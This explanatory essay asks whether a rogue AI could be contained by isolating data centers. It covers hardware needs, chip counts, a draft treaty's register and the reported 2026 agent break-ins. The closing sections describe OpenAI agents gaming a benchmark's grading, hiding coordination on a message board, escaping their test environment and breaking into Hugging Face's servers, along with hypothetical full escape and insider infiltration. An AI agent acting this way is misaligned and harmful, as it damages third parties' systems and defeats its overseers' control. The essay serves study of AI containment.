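# Could a rogue AI be contained by cutting off data centers?

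## The argument for isolation, and what an AI agent needs in order to run

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts against its operators' intentions and that they can no longer correct or stop by ordinary means, such as ending its session or revoking its permissions. Researchers have worried about this for decades, and it became news in 2026, when AI agents broke into outside computer systems during the spring and summer. In September, several researchers at the AI developer Anthropic warned that rogue AI could destroy humanity, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026).

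A common argument for isolation is that AI runs on machines, and people can switch machines off. The most capable models run in data centers, which are large buildings full of specialised chips, so the proposal is to find those buildings and isolate them. Isolating a data center means cutting its network links, its power, or both. Whether this would work depends largely on how much hardware an AI system needs to keep running, and how many places have that much.

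### The containment argument

Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. A dangerous AI needs large clusters of accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic of AI.
2. These clusters sit in a limited number of known facilities.
3. People can cut those facilities off in time.
4. Whatever survives outside them is too weak or too slow to matter.

The same AI might run as a million fast copies on a large cluster or as one slow copy on somebody's spare server. Premise 4 is the claim that the slow copy is no great threat. It would be redundant if a dangerous AI could not run at all without a large cluster.

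The full argument seldom appears in print and is more common in online discussion. Several of the people who have carefully written out parts of it worry about AI and doubt the conclusion. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay by Holden Karnofsky on Cold Takes, raises it as the objection that hostile AIs would be "virtual", so humans could unplug their servers. Karnofsky grants that this would make things harder for them. If the threat became obvious, humans could attack or shut down the few areas where most of the servers are, which would drastically reduce the number of running AIs. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California and want governments to be able to halt dangerous AI development, make a similar concession in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025). They judge that shutting down an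 AI is technically fairly straightforward so long as it runs only in data centers.

Premise 2 has good support for the present. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, writes that relatively few large data centers hold the vast majority of the world's AI chips, weighted by performance. Size also makes a site easier to find. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, treats sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents as hard to hide and sites of about 10,000 as probably within the reach of intelligence services. (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a data-center chip with 80 GB of memory.)

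On premise 3, cutting off a data center is physically simple. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists unplugging the data center from its primary and backup power as one option in an emergency. Outsiders could then confirm the shutdown from the site's power draw, or perhaps by thermal imaging. But a building full of AI chips may also host other computing that people depend on, which would shut down too.

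The steps that must come before a shutdown are harder than the shutdown itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses the term "shutdown assumption" for three conditions: people identify the dangerous activity in time, trace it to components they can reach, and interrupt it without creating a worse hazard. All three can hold, especially for a system with clear boundaries and a rehearsed procedure. They become doubtful once the activity crosses several organisations or supports an essential service. Switching off the original system may also come too late to undo what other people and machines have already done with its output. Axios adds that strong AI systems run across many computers, so there is no single plug to pull. This complicates premise 3 but also supports premise 1.

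Premise 4 has the least support of the four. The closest thing to a defence of it is *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026), which proposes a framework for responding to such emergencies. Gruetzemacher distinguishes eradicating an AI from containing it. A contained AI may survive but can no longer operate freely. An AI active on a global scale would depend on data centers, networks, power, factories and robots, and a remnant that kept only some of these might last locally or regionally without being able to do much. But Gruetzemacher warns that containment measures assume the AI depends on infrastructure that authorities can reach, an assumption that would fail if a sophisticated AI had spread to consumer systems.

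### The reply from ordinary hardware

Premise 1 doesn't distinguish between what training requires and what inference requires. Training produces a model by adjusting billions of numbers, using an enormous quantity of text and other data, until the model performs well. Inference is running the finished model. Barnett writes that a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (graphics processing units, the most common type of accelerator) to train, and then run on a single cluster of only a few. So a model might need a giant facility to be trained but not to run. The argument for isolation requires premise 1 to be true of inference, but the very large GPU counts are for training.

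The Cold Takes essay shows the same gap, starting from the hardware used for training. Using a forecasting framework by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky estimates that whoever trained the first AI with roughly human abilities could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each. The exact figure deserves little weight, because it rests on guesses about a system that the essay places around 2036. But if the hardware for one training run can run hundreds of millions of copies, a very small fraction of that hardware can still run many.

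Another objection is that a trained model is a file, and people can copy files. Developers routinely train with many instances of a model on different chips and save numerous versions along the way. Nobody has a method for proving to a suspicious outsider that every copy is gone, and Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. If a dangerous model's file left its developer, Barnett thinks the model could very likely run on a cluster too small for any monitoring scheme to cover. But Barnett's category of dangerous models is broad. It includes systems that could directly cause a catastrophe, systems that could substantially help to build such a system, and systems that somebody could modify into either.

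Containment also depends on how many machines the AI is running on. Barnett and colleagues compare two cases. In the hopeful one, the AI has reached only a limited number of data centers, which people can easily find and shut off. In the other, many copies run on consumer hardware, and Barnett and colleagues are not sure that shutting such a system down is technically feasible.

*Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity?* describes a scenario exercise in Washington, D.C., in which AI researchers and former officials responded to an AI that had conspicuously gone rogue. The players unplugged all the servers in every country, but this took some months, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. Most of the players agreed afterwards that it would probably find a way to expand again. Because this was a game, it shows only what a well-informed group found plausible, and the result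 presupposes that a superintelligent AI can fit on a few scattered computers, which is the point in dispute.

The reply has gaps too, because a computer that can run a model may not run it well. Many current systems give better answers when they can compute for longer on a problem, and Barnett grants that if dangerous performance required a great deal of this extra computing, perhaps only large clusters could supply it. Linking many small computers also doesn't produce the equivalent of a large one. When several machines share one model, each must pass its intermediate results to the next for every piece of text the model produces, and home internet connections are far slower at this than the links inside a data center. Gruetzemacher, who imagines a model spread across household devices, concedes that the computation and the delays might be excessive. The reply therefore works best if a dangerous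 model fits on one machine or a few machines close together.

The reply gets stronger over time, because researchers keep finding ways to reach a given level of ability with less computing. The estimates Barnett collects put the saving in training at anywhere from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. If a training run needs 10,000 GPUs today, a run of the same length would need a single GPU after a little over eight years at the slow rate, or a little over two years at the fast rate. This extrapolation is very uncertain, since the range is wide and past rates may not last, but it suggests that premise 1 will eventually stop being true, even as a claim about training.

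### Weights, tokens and chips

The dispute is therefore about a model's compute footprint, meaning the chips, memory, power and network capacity it needs to run. The basic quantities are simple.

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a comparatively short program that combines them. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. A hosted model stays on its provider's servers, and customers send it text and get text back over the internet without holding the weights. This difference matters for isolation because a provider can refuse to serve a hosted model to a particular user or to everybody, but nobody can take back an open-weight model from the people who have already downloaded it.

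Models read and write text in tokens, units of roughly three quarters of an English word. To produce each token, the computer performs a long series of multiplications using the model's weights. An accelerator such as a GPU does many of these multiplications at once. It also has its own fast memory, and the weights should fit there because fetching them from elsewhere slows token production.

Memory speed sets a rough ceiling on how fast a model can run. In the simplest designs, the chip must read every weight once for each token it generates. An H100 reads its memory at a little over 3 terabytes per second, so a 54 GB model can produce at most about sixty tokens per second for a single user. The main memory of an ordinary desktop computer is roughly thirty or forty times slower. The same model there would produce fewer than two tokens per second, or some eighty words a minute, which is very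 slow for software but about as fast as a quick typist. Whether such a survivor is too slow to matter (Premise 4) depends a lot on what it is doing.

### How much memory a model takes

The memory requirement follows from a short formula:

bytes needed = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8, plus working memory for the text being processed

The division by 8 converts bits to bytes. Developers commonly store each parameter in 16 bits. Quantization means storing it in fewer, which shrinks the model at some cost in accuracy. For the weights alone, the formula gives:

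| Parameters | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 billion | 54 GB | 27 GB | 13.5 GB |
| 1 trillion | 2 TB | 1 TB | 500 GB |

In the first row, 27 billion parameters at 16 bits take 27 billion × 16 ÷ 8, or 54 billion bytes, which fits on one H100 with 26 GB to spare. At 4 bits the same model takes 13.5 GB, which fits on a good gaming card. A trillion parameters at 8 bits take 1 TB, which is also the approximate size Barnett reports for the top open-weight models. Thirteen H100s would hold the weights, which means two servers, since these chips usually come eight to a server. The largest models therefore need somewhat more than "only a few GPUs", at least on H100s, but far fewer than 10,000.

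People often forget the second part of the formula, which covers the numbers the computer stores for every token so far as a model works through a text. Storing them saves the computer from recalculating them at each step. In the standard design, the computer keeps two sets of numbers for each layer of the model, so the bytes per token come to 2 × the number of layers × the numbers per set × the bytes per number. A hypothetical but realistic model with 60 layers, 1,024 numbers per set and 2 bytes per number needs about a quarter of a megabyte per token, or about 25 GB for a text of 100,000 tokens.

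With that added, the 27-billion-parameter model needs about 79 GB at 16 bits, which fills the H100. At 4 bits it needs about 38 GB, so it no longer fits on the gaming card that could run it with a short text. Many recent designs store far less per token, so this example is on the heavy side. But long texts are normal for a system that works by itself for hours, so a memory estimate that counts only the weights will be too low.

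### From a model to an agent

A model by itself only turns text into more text. An agent is a model plus an ordinary program, often called a harness or scaffold, that calls the model repeatedly and gives it tools. Newport, in *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, describes the cycle as ask, act, report. The program sends the model a description of the task and the available tools. The model returns text that names an action, such as running a command or opening a web page. The program carries out the action, adds the result to the text, and calls the model again, and this cycle can continue for days.

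These jobs can run on different machines, and at the large developers they generally do. In a discussion of the LessWrong post *But have the weights left the server?*, one commenter quoted a description of the usual layout. An inference server holds the weights and runs the model. A scaffold server keeps track of the loop, calls the inference server and interprets the output. An execution server runs the agent's commands. The three servers are almost surely separate logically, and probably physically as well.

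Only the inference server needs accelerators. The other two jobs can run on a cheap rented computer or a laptop. An agent can act on machines all over the world while its model stays in one building, so news that an AI has "escaped" may mean only that the agent ran commands on machines it should not have.

### Breaking in, breaking out and full escape

*Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes four types. Breaking in means gaining unauthorised access to someone else's system, by technical means or by trickery, as human criminals do every day. Breaking out means leaving the environment in which the developer confined the agent. Both had already happened when Sourbut wrote in October 2026. Sourbut regarded the other two, full escape and insider infiltration, as still hypothetical but perhaps not far off.

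Sourbut's running example is an attack by a swarm of agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents came from OpenAI, which, according to *But have the weights left the server?*, failed for days to notice that they had left their test environment. The post demands that OpenAI demonstrate that no copy of the model was running on someone else's computer. Several commenters thought such a copy was unlikely. Developers guard their inference servers much more heavily than their test machines, and some limit how much data can flow out of them, so an agent can leave its test environment without getting access to the weights. The post's defenders pointed out that this is an inference from how such systems are normally built. The inference is a good reason to expect that there was no such copy, but OpenAI still needed to demonstrate it.

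The containment argument depends on where the model's weights are. If an agent breaks into or out of a system while its model stays on the developer's servers, premises 1 and 2 hold, because each token still comes from hardware that the developer owns and can locate. The developer can stop serving the model to that agent without shutting down a data center. Only premise 3 is in doubt, because the developer might not notice the breach. One commenter raised an intermediate case, in which the scaffold moves to an outside machine and keeps calling the hosted model. The agent would then be harder to spot, but the developer could still cut off its access to the model.

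In a full escape, the weights run on hardware that the developer does not control. Stopping the original servers no longer stops the AI, and all four premises become relevant. The memory formula sets a minimum on the machines that could host the AI, and the speed of those machines limits what it could do there. If the model installs the working copy itself, without human help, it has self-replicated. An open-weight model doesn't need to escape, since its weights are already on other people's computers, and the remaining question is what somebody's agent does with them.

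Insider infiltration would pose a different difficulty, because the company could easily find and unplug the hardware but would see no reason to. The Cold Takes essay describes AIs that keep running on a company's own servers while appearing in every way to do the company's work.

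## Where the world's AI chips are, and how small a cluster could be found

Premise 2 of the containment argument is that the clusters a dangerous AI needs sit in a limited number of known facilities. People who make this argument often put the number at a few thousand, but they seldom explain whether they mean every data center in the world or only those with many AI chips.

### How many facilities there are

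Commercial directories list roughly ten thousand data centers worldwide, but most hold ordinary servers that run websites, payrolls and email. Nobody publishes a complete list of the ones with AI chips. The best public data come from Epoch AI, a research organisation whose newest count covers 99 AI data centers with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of capacity for computing equipment. With cooling and other overheads, they could draw 20.4 gigawatts, almost twice the peak demand of New York City. The largest is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which has the computing power of about 1.5 million H100 chips.

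Epoch AI counts 99 sites, but one site can include several buildings, up to about 10 km apart, that share an owner or operator. Cutting off all 99 sites would therefore mean cutting off more than 99 buildings.

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, these sites held an estimated share of about 46% of the world's AI computing power on December 3, 2026, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. Epoch AI calculates the share by comparing the sites' computing power with its separate estimate of all the AI chips that manufacturers have sold.

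Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* put the world's total operational AI computing power at 20.2 million H100-equivalents on March 31, 2026. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that growth continued, and if chips take about three months to go from sale to operation, the total in early December would be between 35 and 40 million. The listed sites' share would then be roughly 17 million H100-equivalents, with another 20 million or so elsewhere.

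Those 20 million H100-equivalents could be spread across 2,000 sites if the average unlisted site held 10,000, or 20,000 sites if it held 1,000. The larger average is probably closer to the truth, because a few big companies own most of the chips. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. But these figures cover ownership and don't show where the chips are.

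A different Epoch AI database, which lists individual GPU clusters, including much smaller ones, gives a second rough estimate. Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography* maps this database and counts 786 clusters from 2010 to 2025, of which 482 have both a confirmed location and a confirmed performance. Tech Jack Solutions reports that the database covers 10–20% of the world's GPU-cluster performance. If the missing clusters were as large as the listed ones, there would be about 4,000 to 8,000 in total. The missing ones are probably smaller, since big clusters attract more attention, and that would raise the total. However, some of the listed clusters must have closed by now, and several can share a building, which would lower it.

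A few thousand is a reasonable guess at the number of facilities that hold most of the world's AI computing power, but nobody has counted them. The guess also doesn't include every place with enough chips to run a model.

The data are weakest for China. Epoch AI estimates that about 10% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up there, against 72% in the United States. Yet Globaia's *The Build-out* notes that only three of the 86 sites then in Epoch AI's database were Chinese, which reflects what outsiders can verify from open sources. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds for the same reason. One site Epoch AI has analysed is Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, which its *AI data centers* puts at 7% of Colossus 2's computing power, or about 100,000 H100-equivalents. The Chinese authorities presumably know about many more sites.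 One government may therefore know of facilities that another doesn't, which matters if one country wants to be sure that another has shut its sites down.

### What lies outside the big sites

The five largest owners leave 29% of the world's AI computing power for everybody else. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, so that share was a little under 6 million. Much of it belonged to other large operators, such as SpaceX, the cloud company CoreWeave, and Chinese technology firms. The rest was spread over universities, banks, hospitals, government agencies, small cloud providers and ordinary companies. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* attributes a significant minority of the world total to such "other" customers, but does not divide them into clusters by size. That breakdown matters because cutting off 100,000 chips in one building is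 a very different problem from cutting off the same number spread over 10,000 buildings.

These estimates also leave out smuggled chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggests that smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Epoch AI's estimate is somewhat higher than those of other research groups, although the ranges overlap. Somebody owns and runs these chips, but sales records would show them in the wrong place.

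No AI chip database tries to cover gaming graphics cards. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, for example, counts only dedicated accelerators from the five largest designers. Manufacturers sell tens of millions of graphics cards a year for desktop computers. If one in ten has the 13.5 GB of memory needed to hold a 27-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, that adds several million suitable machines every year. Some owners have also linked gaming cards together. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) mentions customers who bought large numbers of gaming cards to train AI, in breach of the manufacturer's terms.

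Computers with a lot of ordinary memory are another gap. A standard server can hold a terabyte or more, which is enough for the weights of a trillion-parameter model at 8 bits. Such a server could run the model, though slowly. It has almost no computing power as Epoch AI and the draft treaty measure it, because they use H100-equivalents, which count a chip's operations per second and ignore its memory.

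O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that high-end data-center AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced worldwide in 2023, or fewer than one in 400,000. They use this figure to show that rules for AI chips need not affect much else. That seems right for rules about training, which needs these chips in bulk. But the figure also shows how much other hardware exists, which matters if a model can run without these chips.

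The share of computing power in large sites and the number of chips outside them can also rise together. Suppose half of all AI chips are in small sites today, and the world's total then doubles while the share in small sites falls to 30%. Small sites would have 20% more chips than before, even though the industry had become much more concentrated. Something like this may be happening now. Epoch AI found that the record for the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, faster than overall chip sales have grown. Barnett notes that the absolute number of AI chips in smaller countries is also growing rapidly. He thinks the absolute number is what matters, because enough untracked chips could defeat a government's restrictions even if they were a tiny share of the total.

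### A reporting line at sixteen chips

The draft treaty contains the most detailed public plan for finding the smaller clusters. Aaron Scher and three colleagues, including Barnett, published it in November 2025. They mainly want to stop anyone from training more capable AI until researchers know how to make it safe. To do this, a coalition led by the United States and China would require every cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents to be in a declared facility, where inspectors and instruments would check what the chips were doing.

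Governments would have 120 days to locate these clusters and submit a register of them. The register would list where the chips were, their type and number, their serial numbers where available, and how they were connected. Governments would update it at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working until an inspector certified their destruction. Smaller groups of chips could stay where they were, as long as nobody linked them into a larger cluster or used them for prohibited training.

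Large data centers could also stay where they are, under private ownership, with monitoring equipment added. The coalition would move clusters of fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents into a manageable number of secure facilities, and the owners would use their chips remotely, much as cloud customers do now. This would bring the world closer to what premise 2 describes, because there would be fewer sites and a list of them would exist.

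Scher and colleagues expect the difficulty of finding a cluster to depend mostly on its size. The table gives their judgements and their estimates of how long registration would take. The power figures are approximate, based on 700 watts per H100, roughly doubled to cover the whole facility.

| Cluster size in H100s | Power draw | How hard to find | Time to register |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 140 MW | Easy | Day 1 |
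| 10,000 | 14 MW | Probably fairly easy | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 MW | Unclear | Day 10 |
| 100 | 140 kW | Quite difficult below this size | Day 100 |
| 16 | 22 kW | Challenging | Year 2 |
| 1 | 1.4 kW | Outside the plan | Never |

Differences in power use explain much of the pattern in the table. A site that draws 140 megawatts needs large transmission lines, a substation and extensive outdoor cooling equipment, all of which satellites can see. A cluster that draws 22 kilowatts needs less power than a single fast charger for electric cars. Scher and colleagues therefore expect satellites and electricity data to help mainly with sites above 10,000 chips. Below that, investigators would rely on sales records, inspections and interviews with technicians. Near the reporting line, even these become unreliable, and the plan depends more on mandatory reporting, payments to owners who hand over their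 chips, and police work against illegal sales. Scher and colleagues list eleven methods and rate none as useful for finding a single chip.

The treaty's text gives governments 120 days to register every cluster above the size threshold, but the implementation appendix allows two years for those between 16 and 100 chips. Under the appendix's schedule, governments would also have found the clusters above 1,000 chips by the tenth day, although according to the commentary it is unclear whether they can find clusters of that size. The longer estimates seem more believable because few of the methods work well on small clusters.

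All of these estimates are judgements that nobody has tested with a trial search. The closest to a test is Epoch AI's work, which uses commercial satellite images, company statements and public permits. Its researchers look for cooling units, rows of backup generators and a substation, a combination that distinguishes an AI data center from a warehouse or factory. This works well for very large sites. But Epoch AI says there are many data centers below 100 megawatts, roughly the draw of 70,000 H100s, that could add up to a significant amount of computing power. It also has trouble with some Amazon buildings, which can house tens of thousands of chips without obvious cooling equipment outside. A government could do much better because it can demand records and send inspectors. The public evidence supports only the estimates at the top of the table, while those for small clusters are based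 on what governments could do if they tried.

Even a slow search would find most of the computing power quickly if it started with the largest clusters. Scher and colleagues model this using data on AI supercomputers that Pilz and colleagues collected in 2025. They assume that cluster sizes follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few clusters hold most of the chips. In their model, registering the largest clusters first accounts for the great majority of chips within days, but registering the great majority of clusters takes much longer. Finding the chips matters more for enforcing a rule about large training runs, while finding every cluster matters more when a model needs only a small one to run.

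### A terabyte model under the line

Scher and colleagues chose 16 chips with training in mind. Their treaty would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for those above 10^22. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 operations per second at 8-bit precision. If they ran at half that speed, 16 H100s would perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second, reaching 10^22 operations in 7.3 days and 10^24 in two years. Somebody with an undeclared cluster of that size could therefore carry out a medium-sized training run without approval, but a prohibited run would be rather impractical.

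The answer is very different for inference, which this calculation leaves out. Sixteen H100s have 16 × 80, or 1,280 GB, of fast memory. The best open-weight models take about 1,000 GB, which would leave about 280 GB for working memory. In the earlier example, a text of 100,000 tokens needed about 25 GB, so about eleven such texts would fit at once, although the exact number depends on the model's design. Sixteen H100s amount to two ordinary AI servers, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. These servers would be exempt from the duty to register, which applies only to clusters with more than 16 H100-equivalents. The register therefore wouldn't prevent a large model from running on them, though how fast it would run when spread over several servers is a separate question.

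Lowering the threshold would help less than one might expect. Scher and colleagues mention that the coalition might have to reduce it to 8 H100-equivalents. Eight H100s have 640 GB of memory, which is too little for a trillion-parameter model at 8 bits but enough at 4 bits, when the model takes 500 GB. A threshold of six H100s, with 480 GB, would exclude the 4-bit version too, but smaller models would still fit easily. Each reduction would also add clusters to the search, and these would be the hardest to find.

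Another option Barnett mentions is capping the memory of unmonitored clusters to prevent distributed training, in which developers train one model across many small clusters. A memory cap would also come closer to the real constraint on inference, since memory determines which models a cluster can hold. But a cap low enough to exclude a compressed trillion-parameter model would be about half a terabyte. If it applied to ordinary memory as well as the memory on AI chips, it would cover many business servers that have nothing to do with AI.

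Scher and colleagues don't present the register as a way to stop inference. Their treaty deliberately lets people keep using existing AI models, which they do not consider catastrophically dangerous. They count between 50 and 100 models that had exceeded the treaty's upper training limit by mid-2025. Developers have released the weights of many of these, and Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can now prevent people from running them. They argue that the world should stop before anyone trains a model that could cause a catastrophe simply by running. If such a model already existed, they write, governments would need more invasive controls.

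Barnett develops this into a general argument that training is much easier to restrain than inference. Because training a leading model takes so many chips, a government that wants to prevent it can overlook many small clusters, as long as nobody finds a good way to combine them. Once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to find and monitor even the small clusters that could run it. They would also have to recognise forbidden uses at the sites they monitored, or verify that the chips there ran only approved models. Since nobody can prove that every copy of a model is gone, they might have to keep doing this indefinitely. Barnett concludes that it would be far less costly never to train such a model.

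Even a very successful register, covering 99% of the world's AI computing power, would miss about 370,000 H100-equivalents out of a total of about 37 million. If these were scattered in small groups, they would be hard to use for one large training run, but there would be enough for about 23,000 clusters of 16, each with room for a terabyte model. The real number would be lower because many chips sit alone or in smaller groups, but even 2,300 clusters would be a lot to track down in an emergency.

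This is a serious problem for premise 2 as a claim about inference, but it doesn't settle whether containment would fail. An AI confined to the missing 1% would have lost 99% of the world's AI computing power, and premise 4 addresses whether it could do much harm with what remained. It would also have to get onto those clusters. Even when a cluster is missing from a register, its owner usually knows where it is. A university with two AI servers, for example, can find and unplug them. If the authorities could describe what to look for, many owners would presumably check their own machines. But that depends on the owners noticing the AI and wanting to stop it, and a register is useful for the cases where they don't.

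The line would also need to fall over time, as researchers find ways to train equally able models with less computing. The treaty would therefore ban much of the research behind this progress as well as limit chips. Without such a ban, its drafters expect that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that governments could monitor them all, and don't think it would be morally desirable to try.

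### Keeping chips few, large and traceable

Several proposals would make AI chips easier to locate without a treaty. Barnett wants governments to begin by identifying existing chip stockpiles, requiring companies to report their hardware, and doing more to stop smuggling. Governments could also limit direct sales to small buyers and encourage them to rent computing power from cloud companies. A university, for example, would then use chips in a large data center instead of keeping its own in a basement. This would keep chips in fewer places while still letting small users run AI models.

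Barnett also proposes preserving the narrow supply chain for new chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and two or three companies dominate the special memory that AI chips need. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. While production remains this concentrated, governments can record new chips as they leave a small number of factories, which Barnett considers much easier than tracing chips already sold. Export controls on chipmaking equipment could help keep the supply chain narrow, although China is building its own.

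The most ambitious idea is to have the chips report their own location. In the design researchers usually discuss, trusted computers at known places send a chip a coded challenge that only that chip can answer correctly, and time its reply. No signal can travel faster than light, so if the reply arrives within five milliseconds, the chip is at most 750 km away. Measurements from several places can narrow down the area. This would often be enough to tell whether a chip had left the country, which is the main concern for export controls, but it would be much less useful to an emergency team that needed to find the right building.

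Barnett would require new chips to have an always-on, tamper-resistant location mechanism, and a chip that didn't confirm its location would not work. O'Gara and colleagues discuss a related idea, offline licensing, in which a chip operates only while it holds a valid licence. This is more interesting for containment because the authorities could disable a chip without visiting it, by letting its licence lapse. But O'Gara and colleagues list several unsolved problems. The mechanism would have to withstand skilled attackers with physical access to the chip, possibly including governments. It would also have to protect the owners' trade secrets, work with many kinds of chips and networks, and not cost too much.

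Barnett and colleagues rate the technology for tracking shipments and inspecting data centers as highly ready, meaning that no technical obstacle remains. They rate the readiness of monitoring consumer computers and of location tracking built into chips as low, their term for ideas that lack even a working prototype. Scher and colleagues think good mechanisms for tracking chips would take another two to five years to develop. Retrofitting existing chips might take one or two years more, provided somebody already knew where they were. A software update could add weaker tracking sooner, but owners could decline to install it.

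Epoch AI notes that chip sales have grown so quickly that the last two years of shipments make up a large majority of all AI computing power. If every new chip had a locator from 2027 and the growth continued, most of the world's AI computing power would be in chips with locators by about 2029. But the tens of millions of H100-equivalents sold earlier would not have them, and AI chips generally last for several years. Scher and colleagues raise this objection to plans that would track only new chips, arguing that the risk comes from the number of unmonitored chips, however small their share of the total becomes.

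### What a register would cost

Scher and colleagues are fairly open about their plan's drawbacks. It would give up the benefits of more capable AI and the American lead in developing it, and it would hurt the technology industry and financial markets. It could expose sensitive information to foreign inspectors, and it would give governments powers that they could abuse. Scher and colleagues think an unrestrained race would create a worse danger of abuse, since it might leave one company or government in control of a superintelligent AI. Readers who think that outcome unlikely will find the plan much less attractive.

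Many of these problems come from the ban on training, but a chip register has others, beginning with countries and agencies that would not cooperate. Some governments keep AI chips at military sites and may refuse to let rivals inspect them. Barnett also warns that governments that expect restrictions could stockpile chips in advance. A long public negotiation over a register might therefore increase the number of hidden chips before registration began. Scher and colleagues would start with voluntary disclosures and build up to binding rules, which is politically more realistic but leaves more time for stockpiling. They concede that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in mid-2025 to accept such an agreement.

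Owners would face burdens too. The US government would have to pay them fair compensation if it took their chips. Under the draft treaty, owners would keep their property, but small owners would lose physical control of it. Barnett's proposal to steer small buyers towards the cloud would be less of a burden, but would direct even more business to the companies that already own most of the world's AI chips. It could also make isolation more disruptive, because cutting off a building where hospitals, banks and universities all rent computing power would disrupt all of them.

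Containment needs much less than the treaty would provide. Inspectors who enforce a training limit must know what each cluster is computing, while an emergency team mostly needs to know where the clusters are, who runs them and how to reach those people at night. A country could collect that information for its own territory without using international inspectors, developing new chip technology or moving anybody's servers. For the largest sites, much of it is already public. The authorities would also need the legal power to order a shutdown. A contact list would be less complete for smaller clusters, and might never include a company with two AI servers in a back room.

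## The agent escapes of 2026, in which the model stayed on its developer's servers

When an agent runs on a hosted model, responders need to contact only the provider, which can stop the agent by refusing to serve it, no matter where its commands are taking effect. This is currently the best argument for isolation, since the most capable models are hosted.

Five break-ins that came to light between July and September 2026 give some idea of how well cutting off data centers could contain a rogue AI. OpenAI's agents carried out one of them and Anthropic's models the other four. As far as anyone has reported, the weights stayed with the developer each time, but neither developer noticed any of the break-ins until it was over.

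### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model has to break into software through one specified flaw and bring back a hidden string of text as proof. Most of the agents that later caused trouble used an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. The rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public. OpenAI had turned off its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do without them.

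*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what happened next, based on six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone and offline. Many had tasks that were probably impossible, since OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat, and discovered that they could leave one another messages in a shared service for installing software. About 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, mainly to find clues about how to fool the benchmark's grading. They could already work out the hidden strings, but they expected a second check, which OpenAI had never implemented, on how they had obtained them.

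The agents' commands ran in isolated containers in OpenAI's research environment. OpenAI's technical report doesn't describe the servers that ran the models. But OpenAI later moved copies of the research model's weights from its research systems to restricted storage, so the weights had presumably been on those systems throughout.

The agents sent commands, small programs and stolen data to outside machines. On July 11 an agent installed a program on Hugging Face's servers that checked for new commands every five seconds and sent back the results. The agents eventually ran commands on 41 servers, and got from one of them to administrator-level access in several clusters in less than 13 hours. They also downloaded private code, stored files in a stranger's account at another company, and used a customer's rented machine at the cloud provider Modal as a relay. OpenAI's account of what the agents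 took and left behind doesn't mention any model weights. The program on Hugging Face's servers couldn't plan anything itself, so without the agents it would only have kept checking for commands.

At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including the attack's most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues couldn't find out why, but they suspect that some outside process killed the agents, because ones launched at different times had stopped together. Activity at Hugging Face fell sharply, partly for this reason and partly because the attack had found nothing useful about grading. The remaining agents kept going until Hugging Face locked them out the next day. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, posted by skybrian on the forum Tildes, quotes the company's reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions and ends at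 14:14 UTC on July 13.

### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face evicted the agents without knowing whose they were. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reports that its monitoring software flagged the intrusion with the help of language models, and that its staff closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and revoked the stolen credentials. They still didn't know which model had powered the attack, or whether it was hosted or open-weight, so they couldn't have asked the provider to stop serving it. OpenAI could have stopped the model but didn't know that its agents were responsible. On July 17 it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

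OpenAI had missed several earlier signs. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. On June 27 an alarm led security staff to an ExploitGym run, but the people on call said there was no need to stop it. On July 4 the agents' traffic crashed the shared software service. OpenAI rebuilt it, which wiped the message board, and resumed testing on July 7. The agents had a new board by the next day. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI had been closely monitoring only its "highest risk workloads".

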